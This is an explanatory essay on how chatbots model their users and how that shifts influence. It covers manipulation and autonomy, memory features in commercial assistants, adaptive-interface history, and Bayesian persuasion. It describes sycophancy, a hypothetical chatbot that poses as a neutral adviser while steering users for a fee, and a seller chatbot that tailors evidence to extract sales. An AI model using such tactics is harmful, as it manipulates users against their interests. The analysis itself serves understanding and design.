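# How interactive AI systems model their users, and how this changes who influences whom

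## Background: users, user models and influence

A user model is the information a computer system stores or infers about a particular user. It can be a written profile, such as a note that someone is vegetarian and lives near San Francisco, or only a pattern of activity inside a neural network. Personalisation means using that model to change what the system says or does. Adaptive software is decades older than chatbots, but today's chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, can adapt almost every sentence to the user. They run on language models, which are neural networks trained to produce text.

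An answer tailored to a person may help them more than a generic one, but it may also make them easier to steer. This raises three questions that have to be answered separately: whether the system models its user, whether that model makes the system more persuasive, and whether the user ends up with less say over their own beliefs and choices.

### An example: whether to leave a job

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her manager has humiliated her again, and asks whether she should leave her job. Influence can enter at three places. First, the system infers things about her, perhaps from earlier chats that she has a mortgage and a small child, and from the wording of her message that she is tired and leaning towards quitting. Second, it selects a response. It could ask how many months her savings would last, set out the arguments on both sides, advise her to stay until she finds another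 job, or offer to draft a resignation letter. All of these could be accurate and still push her in different directions. Third, she acts, perhaps by resigning or by calling her sister instead. The system may have detailed information about her and still give the answer it would give anyone, or it may give a closely tailored answer that she ignores.

Initiative means starting an action or setting the direction of an interaction. The woman takes the initiative when she asks her question. The chatbot takes it if it proposes a plan she did not ask for or sends her a reminder the next morning. The balance of influence is how much the system changes the user's beliefs, choices and aims, compared with how much the user directs the system. A user may start every conversation and still adopt whatever the chatbot recommends, so initiative is a poor guide to the balance of influence.

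Users also influence the chatbot. If the woman writes that she has basically decided to quit and wants to hear that she is not mad, she is pressing the chatbot to agree. A model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy, and it makes it harder to tell who influenced whom. She supplied the conclusion, but she may become more certain of it because it seemed to come from a second adviser.

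OpenAI's 2026 post *Dreaming* shows pairs of ChatGPT answers to the same request, with and without stored information about the user. Asked to plan free days in Singapore after a work trip, ChatGPT without memory suggests Marina Bay, Chinatown and perhaps the beaches of Sentosa. With memory, it plans the stay around wildlife parks and air conditioning, prefers restaurants that take reservations because this user dislikes cramped solo seating, and advises skipping Sentosa unless the user wants a beach. The second answer is probably better for this person, but personalisation has also removed some options, and someone who sees only the tailored plan cannot tell which. Outdated memories can also cause mistakes. In another pair, one leads ChatGPT to recommend all-night food in Singapore to a user who is back in California.

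### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

*Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) describes the standard way bioethics sorts influence. Rational persuasion works by reason and argument, coercion works by irresistible threats, and manipulation covers everything in between. This last category is very wide, and narrower definitions are more useful for chatbots. Persuasion is changing someone's mind openly, with reasons or information they can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or undermines a person's deliberation, often covertly. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of thirty experts, describes coercion as restricting a person's acceptable alternatives.

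The job example illustrates all of them. A chatbot persuades her if it points out that her savings cover four months of mortgage payments while a job search in her field usually takes six, since she can check both figures. It manipulates her if it poses as a neutral adviser while dwelling on her humiliation, on the instructions of a recruitment firm that runs it and earns a fee for each placement. Her employer's assistant coerces her if it tells her that she will lose her reference unless she withdraws her notice tonight. She understands her situation perfectly well, but the threat makes her options worse.

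*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by chatbots. In its account, a central mark of manipulation is a gap between a stated intent, such as helping or informing, and a hidden one, such as upselling or retaining the user. The recruitment firm fits this description exactly. But secrecy cannot fully explain manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) notes that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet commonly count as manipulation. An appeal to emotion is not enough to make influence manipulative either, since graphic warnings about smoking are not obviously manipulative. Philosophers have proposed accounts based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure, but none has won general agreement.

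Terminology also differs between fields, which matters when comparing results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing beliefs or behaviour, which makes manipulation a harmful subset of persuasion. Its measure of "persuasive efficacy" therefore includes any change of mind the model brings about, whatever the method. The paper also separates harm in the process from harm in the outcome. An attempt to manipulate someone wrongs them even if they see through it, and a successful attempt may or may not leave them worse off.

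Framing is the classic borderline case. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when the surgeon gives a 90% survival rate than when the surgeon gives a 10% fatality rate, though both statements are true and equivalent. Defenders of such nudges argue that the surgeon has to put one figure first, so choosing the helpful one cannot be manipulative. The Stanford entry counters that passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into one another, but this does not entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door. Jenkins and colleagues add that an AI agent supports someone when it tells them to stand up because their vital signs suggest a health risk, but may be exploiting them when it uses the same words mainly to meet an insurer's compliance target.

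In both cases the verdict seems to depend on the influencer's purpose, and it is unclear whether software has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out many versions of an interface and keeps whichever raises purchases. It could end up using tactics that we would call manipulative in a salesman, although nobody chose them. Some philosophers would drop the requirement of intent, some would use "manipulation" in a looser sense, and others say the fault is a lack of care about how the influence works. Experimenters can do a lot without settling this question. Akbulut and colleagues, for instance, count manipulative cues in a model's messages, which doesn't require knowing what, if anything, the model intends.

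### Autonomy

Autonomy is a person's ability to form beliefs, judge values and act in ways they would endorse as their own. Damage to autonomy is a natural explanation of why manipulation is wrong, but manipulation and autonomy are less closely linked than they seem. The philosopher Sarah Buss, whose argument the Stanford entry discusses, holds that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices and so has relatively little to do with autonomy. One reply is that false beliefs stop people from reaching the ends they have chosen. Manipulation may even support autonomy, as when a friend uses a manipulative tactic to keep someone from going back to an abusive partner she has resolved to leave. People can also lose influence over decisions without being manipulated. Jenkins and colleagues worry that as people come to trust an AI agent, they disclose more to it and depend on it more,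 and that the balance of power may shift too gradually for them to notice.

Researchers on human-computer interaction have valued autonomy for decades without agreeing on what it is. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviews 161 papers from 1990 to 2022, only 58 of which explicitly define autonomy or the related term agency. Much of the disagreement is about what a person has to do to count as autonomous. In 122 papers autonomy involves carrying out an action, and in 99 it involves making a decision (a paper could fall under several headings). Only 41 address whether the outcome fits the person's values, and 24 address how technology shapes those values. A chatbot that drafts the woman's resignation letter carries out some of the action but leaves the decision to her. If it tells her to resign and she complies, it has taken over much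 of the decision. If months of conversation with it persuade her that career success matters more than anything else, it has influenced the values she will use to judge all later advice.

The papers also treat autonomy differently, with 113 dealing with people's actual ability to act and 79 with their experience of control. In two of the studies, researchers used electrical stimulation to trigger participants' muscles before they could react. When the researchers delayed the stimulation slightly, but still delivered it before the participants' own response, participants felt more strongly that they had acted themselves. Users' reports of feeling in control are therefore weak evidence that they were in control. Bennett and colleagues warn that a company could use the feeling of choice to excuse giving people less actual choice.

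People sometimes give up control in the moment to gain it over the longer term. Some block distracting websites to keep to their long-term goals, and some people with mild cognitive impairment accept a veto on risky sites so they can keep browsing alone. The papers also differ on how autonomy relates to other people, with 50 stressing independence from them and 54 stressing dependence on them. If autonomy meant independence, the woman would lose some of it by calling her sister. The definition above avoids this result, because people can take advice and still endorse the choice as their own. That definition is hard to test, however, because endorsement may take months to show, and Bennett and colleagues found no study in their collection that followed outcomes such as well-being or sense of self over the long term.

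### How a chatbot learns and what it remembers

Companies train chatbots in two broad stages. In pretraining, a program runs enormous quantities of text through the network and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of a word. The network learns facts and grammar, and also regularities in how different sorts of people write. Jenkins and colleagues note that it may also learn the manipulative strategies in human writing. In the later stage, people or another AI model compare answers and mark the better one, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback or, when an AI model does the marking, from AI feedback. If the raters prefer answers that agree with them to correct ones, this training can teach the model sycophancy.

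An ordinary conversation does not change the model's weights. With each new message, the software feeds the conversation so far back into the model, which infers from that text, each time, who the user is. To carry anything over to a later chat, the company has to store it outside the model and insert it into the text the model reads.

ChatGPT's memory feature began in April 2024 with short notes, saved mostly when users explicitly asked. A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats without being asked, and in 2026 it made a much-extended form of that process the basis of the feature. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources can now include past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a summary, but it may leave things out, and the list of sources that can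 appear under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it.

Claude's memory, then a running summary, became available to all free and paid users in March 2026, according to Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it*. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* later announced a switch to separate topics, which Claude updates during the chat and the user can edit one by one. Memory is on by default for individual plans, according to Anthropic's current help page, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It excludes sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics unless the user opts in, and excludes some facts, such as immigration status and criminal history, even then. For Gemini, Woodward (2026) announced an optional feature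 in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that connects data from Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Google promises only that Gemini "will try" to reference or explain the connected information it used.

These settings pages cover the written part of the user model, but not what a model infers from the current message. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of someone who often asks an AI agent to read messages aloud, which reveals something about their eyesight even if they never mention it. Switching memory off limits what the company's software carries forward, but the model can still draw conclusions from every line the person types.

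### Reading the numbers

Experiments on persuasion usually ask people to place their view on a scale from 0 to 100, and report the shift in percentage points. The effect is the difference between this shift and the shift in a control group. If people who talk to a chatbot move from 50 to 62 on average, and people in the control group move from 50 to 54, the effect is 8 percentage points. What the effect measures depends on what the control group did. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to slanted reading. The average also doesn't show how the effect is distributed, since 8 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that one person in ten moved by 80.

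For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone signs a petition, researchers often report a change in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Doubling the odds gives 0.5, which corresponds to a chance of 33%, not 40%. Readers need the starting rate to interpret a change in odds, because doubling the odds raises a 50% chance to 67% but a 2% chance to just under 4%.

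### Kinds of evidence

Economic theory can show what a persuader would gain from information about a listener, under certain assumptions. Simulations can show that a training method produces manipulative behaviour towards simulated users, which are programs playing the part of a person. Akbulut and colleagues caution that such tests are only as good as the program's likeness to real people. Researchers study the network itself with probes, simple classifiers that read a property such as the user's apparent age from its internal activity. They also use steering, which changes that activity along a chosen direction, to see whether the answers change. These methods can show that a model represents its user and acts on the representation, but no person receives the answers in these experiments.

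Only randomised experiments on people can isolate what a chatbot causes them to believe or do, but a paid participant discussing an assigned topic has less at stake than someone making a real decision about their job. Usage records come from real conversations and can show how often worrying patterns occur, including those that researchers call situational disempowerment. However, they lack a control group and seldom show what the user did afterwards. Reports of single cases sometimes follow a person for months and can establish that something has happened at least once, but not how common it is.

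## Design frameworks: from presenting information to adapting to the user

### The same display for everyone

Researchers first studied human-computer interaction mainly as a problem of presentation, asking how to arrange controls and displays so that people could work the machine. The psychologist Donald Norman gave the field much of its vocabulary in *Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986). He described a gulf of execution, between what a person intends and the actions a system allows, and a gulf of evaluation, between what the system shows and what the person expects or needs to know. Someone who wants to free space on a Unix computer faces a problem of execution if she doesn't know that the command for deleting a file is "rm". She faces a problem of evaluation after typing it, because the screen shows nothing to confirm that the file has gone. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, in *Direct Manipulation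 Interfaces*, used the same gulfs to analyse why some interfaces feel more direct than others. For example, dragging a file icon onto a picture of a bin resembles what the person wants to do, and she can see the result.

In this field, information design means choosing what content to display and in what order. (Economists use the term for a persuader's choice of what to reveal to a listener.) Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, recommended starting with an overview, then letting people zoom in, filter out what they do not want and call up details. He demonstrated the approach in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), the printed version of two conference debates. His laboratory's FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as coloured dots, with year on the horizontal axis and popularity on the vertical. Users dragged a slider to remove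 long films or pressed a button to keep only dramas, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 dots were left.

A display like this still influences people. Putting popularity on an axis makes hits easy to find, while a good film that few people rented sits near the bottom of the screen. But every user starts from the same display, so two people can compare what they saw, and a critic can show others what is wrong with the layout. The designer needs only a general idea of who will use the program.

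### What a user model adds

To show why a cooperative program has to infer its users' goals and plans, Kass and Finin (1989), in *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems*, describe a traveller who tells a station attendant that he has a plane to catch at 5:15 and asks when the next train to the airport leaves. If that train will arrive too late, a helpful attendant doesn't just give the departure time but says so and perhaps suggests another route. In another of their examples, a student asks a course adviser whether Professor Smith is teaching Expert Systems next semester. The adviser could reply that Smith will teach it the following year, that Professor Jones is teaching it instead, or that Smith is teaching a different course. All of these may be true, but which one helps depends on whether the student wants the course, the professor or both. The adviser's picture of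 the student therefore determines which true answer she hears.

In 2001 the computer scientist Gerhard Fischer described the aim as saying the right thing at the right time in the right way. To choose what to say, a program needs to know the user's goal. To choose when to say it, the program needs some sign of what she is concentrating on, and to choose the wording, it needs an estimate of what she already understands. Fischer's formula leaves open who judges what is right, which matters when the program's owner and user want different things.

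By the early 1990s, tutoring programs, help systems and adaptive menus all kept some model of the user. Benyon and Murray, in *Applying user modelling to human-computer interaction design*, argued that such systems share an architecture of three models. The user model covers what a person knows or misunderstands about the software, her background and interests, and stable psychological traits such as spatial ability. The domain model describes the application at several levels, from its purpose down to physical actions. For the Unix command above, these levels include the goal of making room for new files, the fact that "rm" removes files, and the keystrokes "rm foo". The interaction model connects the user model to the domain model. It contains a log of keystrokes, mouse movements and timings, and rules for drawing conclusions from the log and adapting the software in response.

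Suppose someone using a word processor places the cursor and chooses "cut" without selecting any text. The log records these actions. The domain model specifies that cutting requires a selection, so a rule can mark the action as a probable mistake. If she does it repeatedly, another rule may record in the user model that she does not understand how selection works, and the program can then offer an explanation. Benyon and Murray do not count facts the program cannot use, such as an entry in a separate personnel database, as a user model. They also exclude designers' background assumptions, such as that everyone can use a mouse. Some researchers of the period also required the model's assumptions to be explicit and separate from the rest of the program. Language models do not fit that requirement well, because some of their information about the user exists only as internal activity.

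Jameson (2007), in *Adaptive Interfaces and Agents*, divides adapting to a user into two steps: acquiring a user model and applying it. Amazon acquires one from a customer's purchases and ratings, and applies it by recommending related items. The division is useful because either step can go wrong without the other. A shop might correctly infer that a customer is short of money, then use this to show her cheaper goods or to offer her an expensive loan. Better inference would not make the loan better for her. Jameson lists what vendors gain from recommendations: more visitors buy something, the shop can suggest further products that customers had not considered, and people who think a shop understands them tend to come back. Shops often make these gains by serving customers well, but they can also make them without doing so.

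Adaptive systems can sometimes choose settings that users could hardly choose themselves. For example, some people hold keys down longer than they intend, so letters repeat. The best delay before repetition starts varies from person to person and, for some, from day to day, and users may have no idea what it should be. Jameson describes an IBM system that works out the delay from a person's typing and adjusts it cautiously. These automatic changes could have made the keyboard unpredictable, but the system's developers found no such problem.

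### What adaptation costs the user

Jameson lists five possible drawbacks of adaptation. An adaptive system may be harder to predict and understand, harder to control, more distracting and more invasive of privacy, and it may narrow what its users come across. Users can sometimes predict a change without being able to control it. Microsoft's Smart Menus, for example, hid commands that a person rarely used, and moved a hidden command into view once she had chosen it. She could be certain that the menu would change, but she couldn't control whether it did. In a field study that Jameson discusses, McGrenere and colleagues gave experienced Word users a version in which they added and removed menu items themselves. After several weeks most preferred it to Smart Menus, though opinions varied considerably.

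Benyon and Murray raise the problem of "hunting", in which the user changes her habits to suit the program while the program changes to suit her old habits, so she has to learn the interface again. They ask whether the system alone should control adaptation or the user should have to agree to it. Asking for her approval restores some control but interrupts her more often. Another remedy is to show people their own user model. Jameson cites studies of a tutoring program for database queries in which learners benefited from seeing the program's estimate of their progress and from help in choosing their next problem. Benyon and Murray had warned much earlier that the accuracy of user models would sharpen the moral question of how far people should be able to inspect and change them.

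Narrowed experience is the drawback of adaptive systems that bears most directly on who influences whom. Jameson gives the example of an Amazon customer who relies on recommendations and learns a lot about Frederick Forsyth's books but little about anything else on sale. This is harder to notice than an annoying pop-up, because the customer has no obvious way of knowing what he has missed. One reply is that people should decide for themselves whether to learn about a subject or save time by delegating, which is reasonable if they have some idea of what they are giving up.

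### Direct control or software agents

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, Shneiderman's opponent in the 1997 debates, defined a software agent by how it differs from ordinary software. It is personalised, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as the user's interests change. Maes argued that the Web was too large and changeable to display on a screen, that new users had little training, and that people had more and more to keep track of. Overloaded people delegate to assistants, and she expected them to delegate to software too. One of her group's agents, Letizia, recorded the pages a person visited, extracted common keywords and searched ahead through the links on the current page.

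Shneiderman wanted people to understand the display, predict what the system would do and take responsibility for their decisions. He illustrated the value of an overview with a plot of 4,700 juvenile justice cases, showing each young person's age and the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, but many cases took far longer. The plot also contained odd lines of dots, which his team first took for a bug. The lines represented young people whom police had brought in on the same day, in the same county, for possession of narcotics. He found it hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns.

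This is a good argument about exploration. An agent that learns from a person's past interests finds more of what she already looks for, so it would be unlikely to turn up the drug raids, which nobody had been looking for. The argument is much weaker as a reply to Maes's point about scale, because nobody can plot the whole Web on two axes. The two sides were largely defending tools for different jobs.

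They also differed over responsibility. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague used that camera to photograph the debate, and most of the pictures were blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. In a printed aside, Shneiderman blamed himself for giving no instructions, the colleague for not knowing how the camera chose its focus, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback. Responsibility will be harder to assign for advice that a program has selected from a private profile than for a blurred photograph.

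According to the textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025), both speakers later agreed that users should be able to manipulate their agents directly. The chapter also sets out a ten-level scale of how much control the computer has. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows the selection, and at level 4 it suggests a single option. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it ignores her. A user model becomes important as early as level 3, where it can determine which options are removed.

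### When to act unasked

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research combined the two approaches in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). In a mixed-initiative system, either the user or the software can start an action. His example was LookOut, which ran alongside Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely she was to want to schedule something, using a classifier trained initially on about 1,000 messages. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened her calendar and filled in a draft appointment. If it could not identify a day, it displayed the most relevant week, on the principle that it is better to do less, but correctly, than to risk a precise mistake.

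Horvitz derived the choice of whether to act from expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let p be the probability that the user wants help. Compared with staying silent, acting gives her a benefit B if she wants help and a loss C if she does not. Acting is better on average when p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C/(B + C).

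If a correct guess gains 1 (B) and a wrong interruption loses 0.5 (C), the system should act when p exceeds 0.5/1.5, or one third. A user deep in another task loses more from an interruption, and if C rises to 2, the threshold rises to two thirds. A user in a hurry loses more without help, which raises B and lowers the threshold.

The system can also ask first whether the user wants help. Suppose that asking is worth 0.8 when she does, because answering takes a moment, and −0.1 when she does not. Asking is then better than staying silent when p, the probability that she wants help, exceeds 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. Acting is better than asking only when p exceeds two thirds. Between these two thresholds, the system should ask.

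Horvitz specifies that the expected value is value for the user, but the company that runs a system can put its own numbers into the formula. If it counts only 0.1 of the 0.5 that the user loses from a wrong interruption, the threshold for acting falls to 0.1/1.1, about 9%. When p is 20%, the user's expected loss from an interruption is 0.2 (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2), while the company calculates a gain of 0.12. If the company also earns 0.1 from each interruption, welcome or not, the threshold drops to zero.

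In this example, the user model is unchanged but now serves a different party. The estimate of p is the same and may be perfectly accurate, so a test of the system's predictions would not reveal the change. A system can also serve a different party through the content of its answers. Kass and Finin describe IMP, an early program by Jameson that answered questions about an apartment and could be given a bias for or against it. With a favourable bias, it volunteered attractive details and played down the drawbacks, but was designed to appear objective, much like the recruitment firm's chatbot that poses as a neutral adviser.

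LookOut offered some protection by letting users set the values or the thresholds themselves. This takes the choice of C away from the company, although an inflated estimate of p would still produce too many interruptions. Horvitz's approach remains influential. Mutlu, in slides for a university course on interaction design, calls it the foundational framework for proactive intelligent systems.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

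Horvitz's group had been working on the problem since 1993 in a project to build automated help for Microsoft Excel. Its main paper, *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998, reposted in 2013), begins with studies in which volunteers did spreadsheet tasks after hearing that an experimental help system would track their activity and offer advice. In fact, human experts in another room watched a copy of the screen and typed the advice. The experts could work out what the volunteers were trying to do, but often only after a period of confusion.

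Volunteers took bad advice seriously even though they knew the system was experimental, and would start trying out the features it mentioned. The expert watching them took this as confirmation of his guess, so he sent more advice in the same direction. A wrong model of the user thus changed her behaviour until the model seemed right. The same thing can happen with any system that learns from people's reactions to its own suggestions. With practice the experts became more cautious, broke their advice into small steps and phrased it conditionally, beginning with "if you are trying to".

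The prototype replaced the experts with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that the program updates as evidence arrives, such as the user searching through menus, pausing suddenly or undoing an action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of users need help at a given moment, and that those users are three times as likely as others to pause and five times as likely to search through several menus. The odds that a user needs help start at 1 to 9. A pause raises them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A menu search then raises them to 15 to 9, or about 63%, if the two clues are independent. With a threshold of one third, the program stays silent after the pause and offers help after the search. With a threshold of 9%, it would offer help before the user had done anything.

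Lumière also kept a lasting profile of each user's skills and let the user set the threshold for offering advice. Horvitz's web page *Lumiere Project* describes a "volume control" that appeared with every piece of unrequested advice, with a slider running from "bother me less" to "bother me more". The advice came in a small window that did not interrupt typing and disappeared with a short apology if the user ignored it.

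In January 1997 Microsoft released the Office Assistant, an animated helper whose best-known form was a paperclip. Microsoft's page *The Lumiere Project* describes the prototypes as the basis for "components of" the Assistant. The product covered far more topics than the prototype, but it kept no lasting profile of the user, did not take her skill into account and used only her most recent actions. Its Bayesian part offered help only on request, and the Office team added a fairly simple set of rules for unrequested tips. Horvitz writes that when his group heard of this plan, it was concerned that the tips would distract people.

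Jameson reports that the Assistant met a mixed reception, partly because its task was so hard but especially because many people found it obtrusive. It was a poor test of Horvitz's approach, since the part that interrupted people used neither his expected-utility calculation nor a threshold chosen by the user. It better shows that a product can keep a system's ability to act unprompted while dropping the user model and controls meant to restrain it. It is also unclear whether the complete Lumière would have succeeded, because the project's paper reports no trial comparing the full prototype with ordinary help.

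### One loop for person and machine

The systems of the 1990s handled narrow tasks and mostly used hand-written rules or probabilities. In *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, Schrills and Franke (2026) propose a framework for systems that act more independently. They describe the person and the machine as control loops. A thermostat compares the temperature it measures with a target and switches the heating to close the gap, and a person adjusting an oven does something similar. When people and AI work on a task together, their loops join, and the framework includes three qualities for judging how well the loops do so.

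The first, input adequacy, means that the person and the machine together have enough information for the task, and that it is sufficiently correct. In emergency care, an algorithm may predict from health data what resources a patient will need, while only the staff know that the patient does not speak the local language and will need more. Reference consonance means that the two sides' objectives and methods do not contradict each other. It is missing when a moderation tool rewards curt, punitive replies but the community's manager wants to mentor newcomers. Output operativity means that both sides can act in ways that benefit the task. A home energy system's message "High tariff now" is accurate, but a suggestion to run the dishwasher at 22:00 and save about €0.34 gives the person something to do.

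These distinctions help locate problems in the example of the woman thinking of leaving her job. A chatbot that does not know how long her savings would last lacks an important input. The recruitment firm's chatbot fails on reference consonance because its objective is to earn a placement fee, though she may not notice the conflict. Operativity depends on who defines the task. A finished resignation letter is very useful if the task is to resign, but much less useful if she is still deciding.

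Schrills and Franke expect people to notice a system's shortfalls and correct them. Users of COVID-19 exposure apps, for example, added their own knowledge about masks and ventilation when the apps' risk scores left these out. But a person who senses a conflict with the system can also resolve it by changing what she thinks or wants. Suppose a woman starts out wanting a quieter life, and after a month with a career chatbot wants a promotion. Reference consonance has improved, just as it would have if the chatbot had learned to respect her original wish. The definition counts both outcomes as success, even though the chatbot changed her goal in the first case and adapted to it in the second.

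Schrills and Franke present the model as a conceptual framework and design aid, not a validated predictive theory. They leave open whether the qualities are independent of one another, whether they predict behaviour better than existing concepts such as trust, and how to measure them reliably. Such frameworks can show where influence may enter and what follows from stated assumptions. Horvitz's formula gives the correct threshold for any B and C, but researchers still have to measure how much an interruption harms a real user. Existing questionnaires are only a start. One item that Schrills and Franke link to reference consonance has users rate whether the agent knew enough about their goals to collaborate. This measures users' impressions, and Bennett and colleagues' review showed that people can feel in control when they are not. To find out whether the career chatbot learned the woman's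 aims or changed them, researchers would need a record of what she wanted before the first conversation.

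## Economic theory: what a persuader gains by knowing the listener

Horvitz's formula concerns when a system should speak up, whereas economists who study information design ask what to reveal. A sender decides what evidence a rational receiver will see, and the receiver then acts in her own interest. The sender cannot pay her, threaten her or misreport the evidence, so all the sender's influence comes from deciding how much she finds out.

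### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the standard model with the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers both mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (The model assumes she sides with the prosecutor in an exact tie.) Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the full result.

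With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that means all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of those incriminated are then guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60. She does this knowing that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions.

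The fraction 3/7 comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If x is the chance that an innocent defendant looks guilty, the probability of guilt after an incriminating result is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7x), which equals 0.5 when x is 3/7. With a larger x the judge would convict no one, and with a smaller x the prosecutor would win fewer convictions.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the only constraint on a rational receiver's beliefs is that they average out to the belief she started with. Here, the judge starts at 0.3 and convicts at 0.5 or above, so the prosecutor can get convictions in at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of cases. The prosecutor reaches that maximum by leaving her at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. In general, if a receiver starts at probability p and acts only at a higher threshold t, the sender can get her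 to act at most p/t of the time.

The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. If she acquitted everyone, she would decide 70 out of 100 cases correctly. With the investigation, she convicts 30 innocent people and still decides 70 cases correctly. With full information, she would decide all 100 correctly.

### Two users and one seller

The prosecutor knows how sure the judge must be to convict, but a seller with many customers may not know how sure each one must be to buy, so a user model is valuable to the seller. Suppose a shop's chatbot recommends products, each of which is good with probability 0.3, and the shop only wants sales. User A gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one. User B gains the same from a good product but loses 3 from a bad one. If q is the probability that the product is good, A expects to gain q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, so she buys when q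 is at least 0.5. B expects to gain q − 3(1 − q), or 4q − 3, so he buys when q is at least 0.75. Half of all users are like A and half are like B, and both know how the chatbot decides what to recommend.

If the chatbot tells everyone the truth, both users buy only good products. Each buys 30% of the time and gains 0.3 on average.

A chatbot that cannot tell the users apart has to apply one standard to both. The shop does better if the chatbot aims for a belief of 0.75. It then recommends products 0.3/0.75 = 40% of the time and both users buy, so overall sales are 40%. If it aimed for 0.5, it would recommend products 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the time, but only A would buy, so overall sales would be 30%. Mixing the two standards does not improve on aiming for 0.75. Out of 100 products, the chatbot with the 0.75 standard recommends all 30 good ones and 10 of the bad ones. A gains 30 − 10 = 20, or 0.2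 per product, and B gains 30 − 3 × 10 = 0.

Now suppose the chatbot can identify each user. It treats B as before, but for A it relaxes the standard to 0.5 and recommends 60 products out of 100, of which 30 are good and 30 bad. A's gain falls to zero, and overall sales rise to 50%, the average of 60% for A and 40% for B.

| What the chatbot does | A buys | B buys | Overall sales | A's gain | B's gain |
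|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no evidence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Tells everyone the truth | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Applies one standard to both | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Applies a separate standard to each | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A's gain of 0.2 depended on B's caution, because the shop could not lower its standard for her without losing him. She loses that protection once the chatbot can treat them separately. She would have trouble noticing the loss, because she is still right to follow each recommendation and is no worse off than if the chatbot had told her nothing. This is true of any rational receiver, who can always ignore what she hears. She could see the loss only by comparing the tailored evidence with the evidence she would otherwise have received.

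The size of the loss also depends on the mix of users. If more than two thirds are like A, the shop does better with the lax standard even when it cannot tell users apart, because 60% of more than two thirds is more than 40%. A then gains nothing with or without a user model. Identifying users only lets the shop sell to B as well, and B gains nothing either.

### When the system wants what the user wants

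If the chatbot's only aim is to serve the user, it tells both A and B whether the product is good. Each gains 0.3, and knowing which user it is talking to makes no difference. A user model helps when there is more to say than the user has time to read. A chatbot that knows A is sensitive to noise and B is short of money can give each of them the two facts, out of forty, that might change their decision. Each then makes the same choice they would have made after reading all forty, with less reading.

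Even a system that chooses in its users' interest can serve some of them poorly if its model of them is inaccurate. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (2025) considers a benevolent algorithm that picks one of two items for each consumer after a noisy reading of their taste. If 20% of consumers prefer the less popular item, the algorithm should offer it only when the reading is at least four times as likely to come from someone in that minority as from someone in the majority. Very noisy readings rarely meet this standard, so almost everyone gets the popular item. A more accurate model would mostly benefit people with unusual tastes.

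Most real systems fall between pure service and pure salesmanship. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist can fund a study to inform a politician who wants the best policy for society. The lobbyist's preferred policy is a weighted average of the best policy and a fixed extreme one. If the best policy has more than half the weight, he funds a study that reveals everything, and if it has less than half, he funds none. His choice depends on how much his preferred policy changes with the facts, not on how extreme the fixed policy is. However, closer agreement does not always produce more information, because a persuader who is already close to getting his way may need to reveal less.

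### What users keep to themselves

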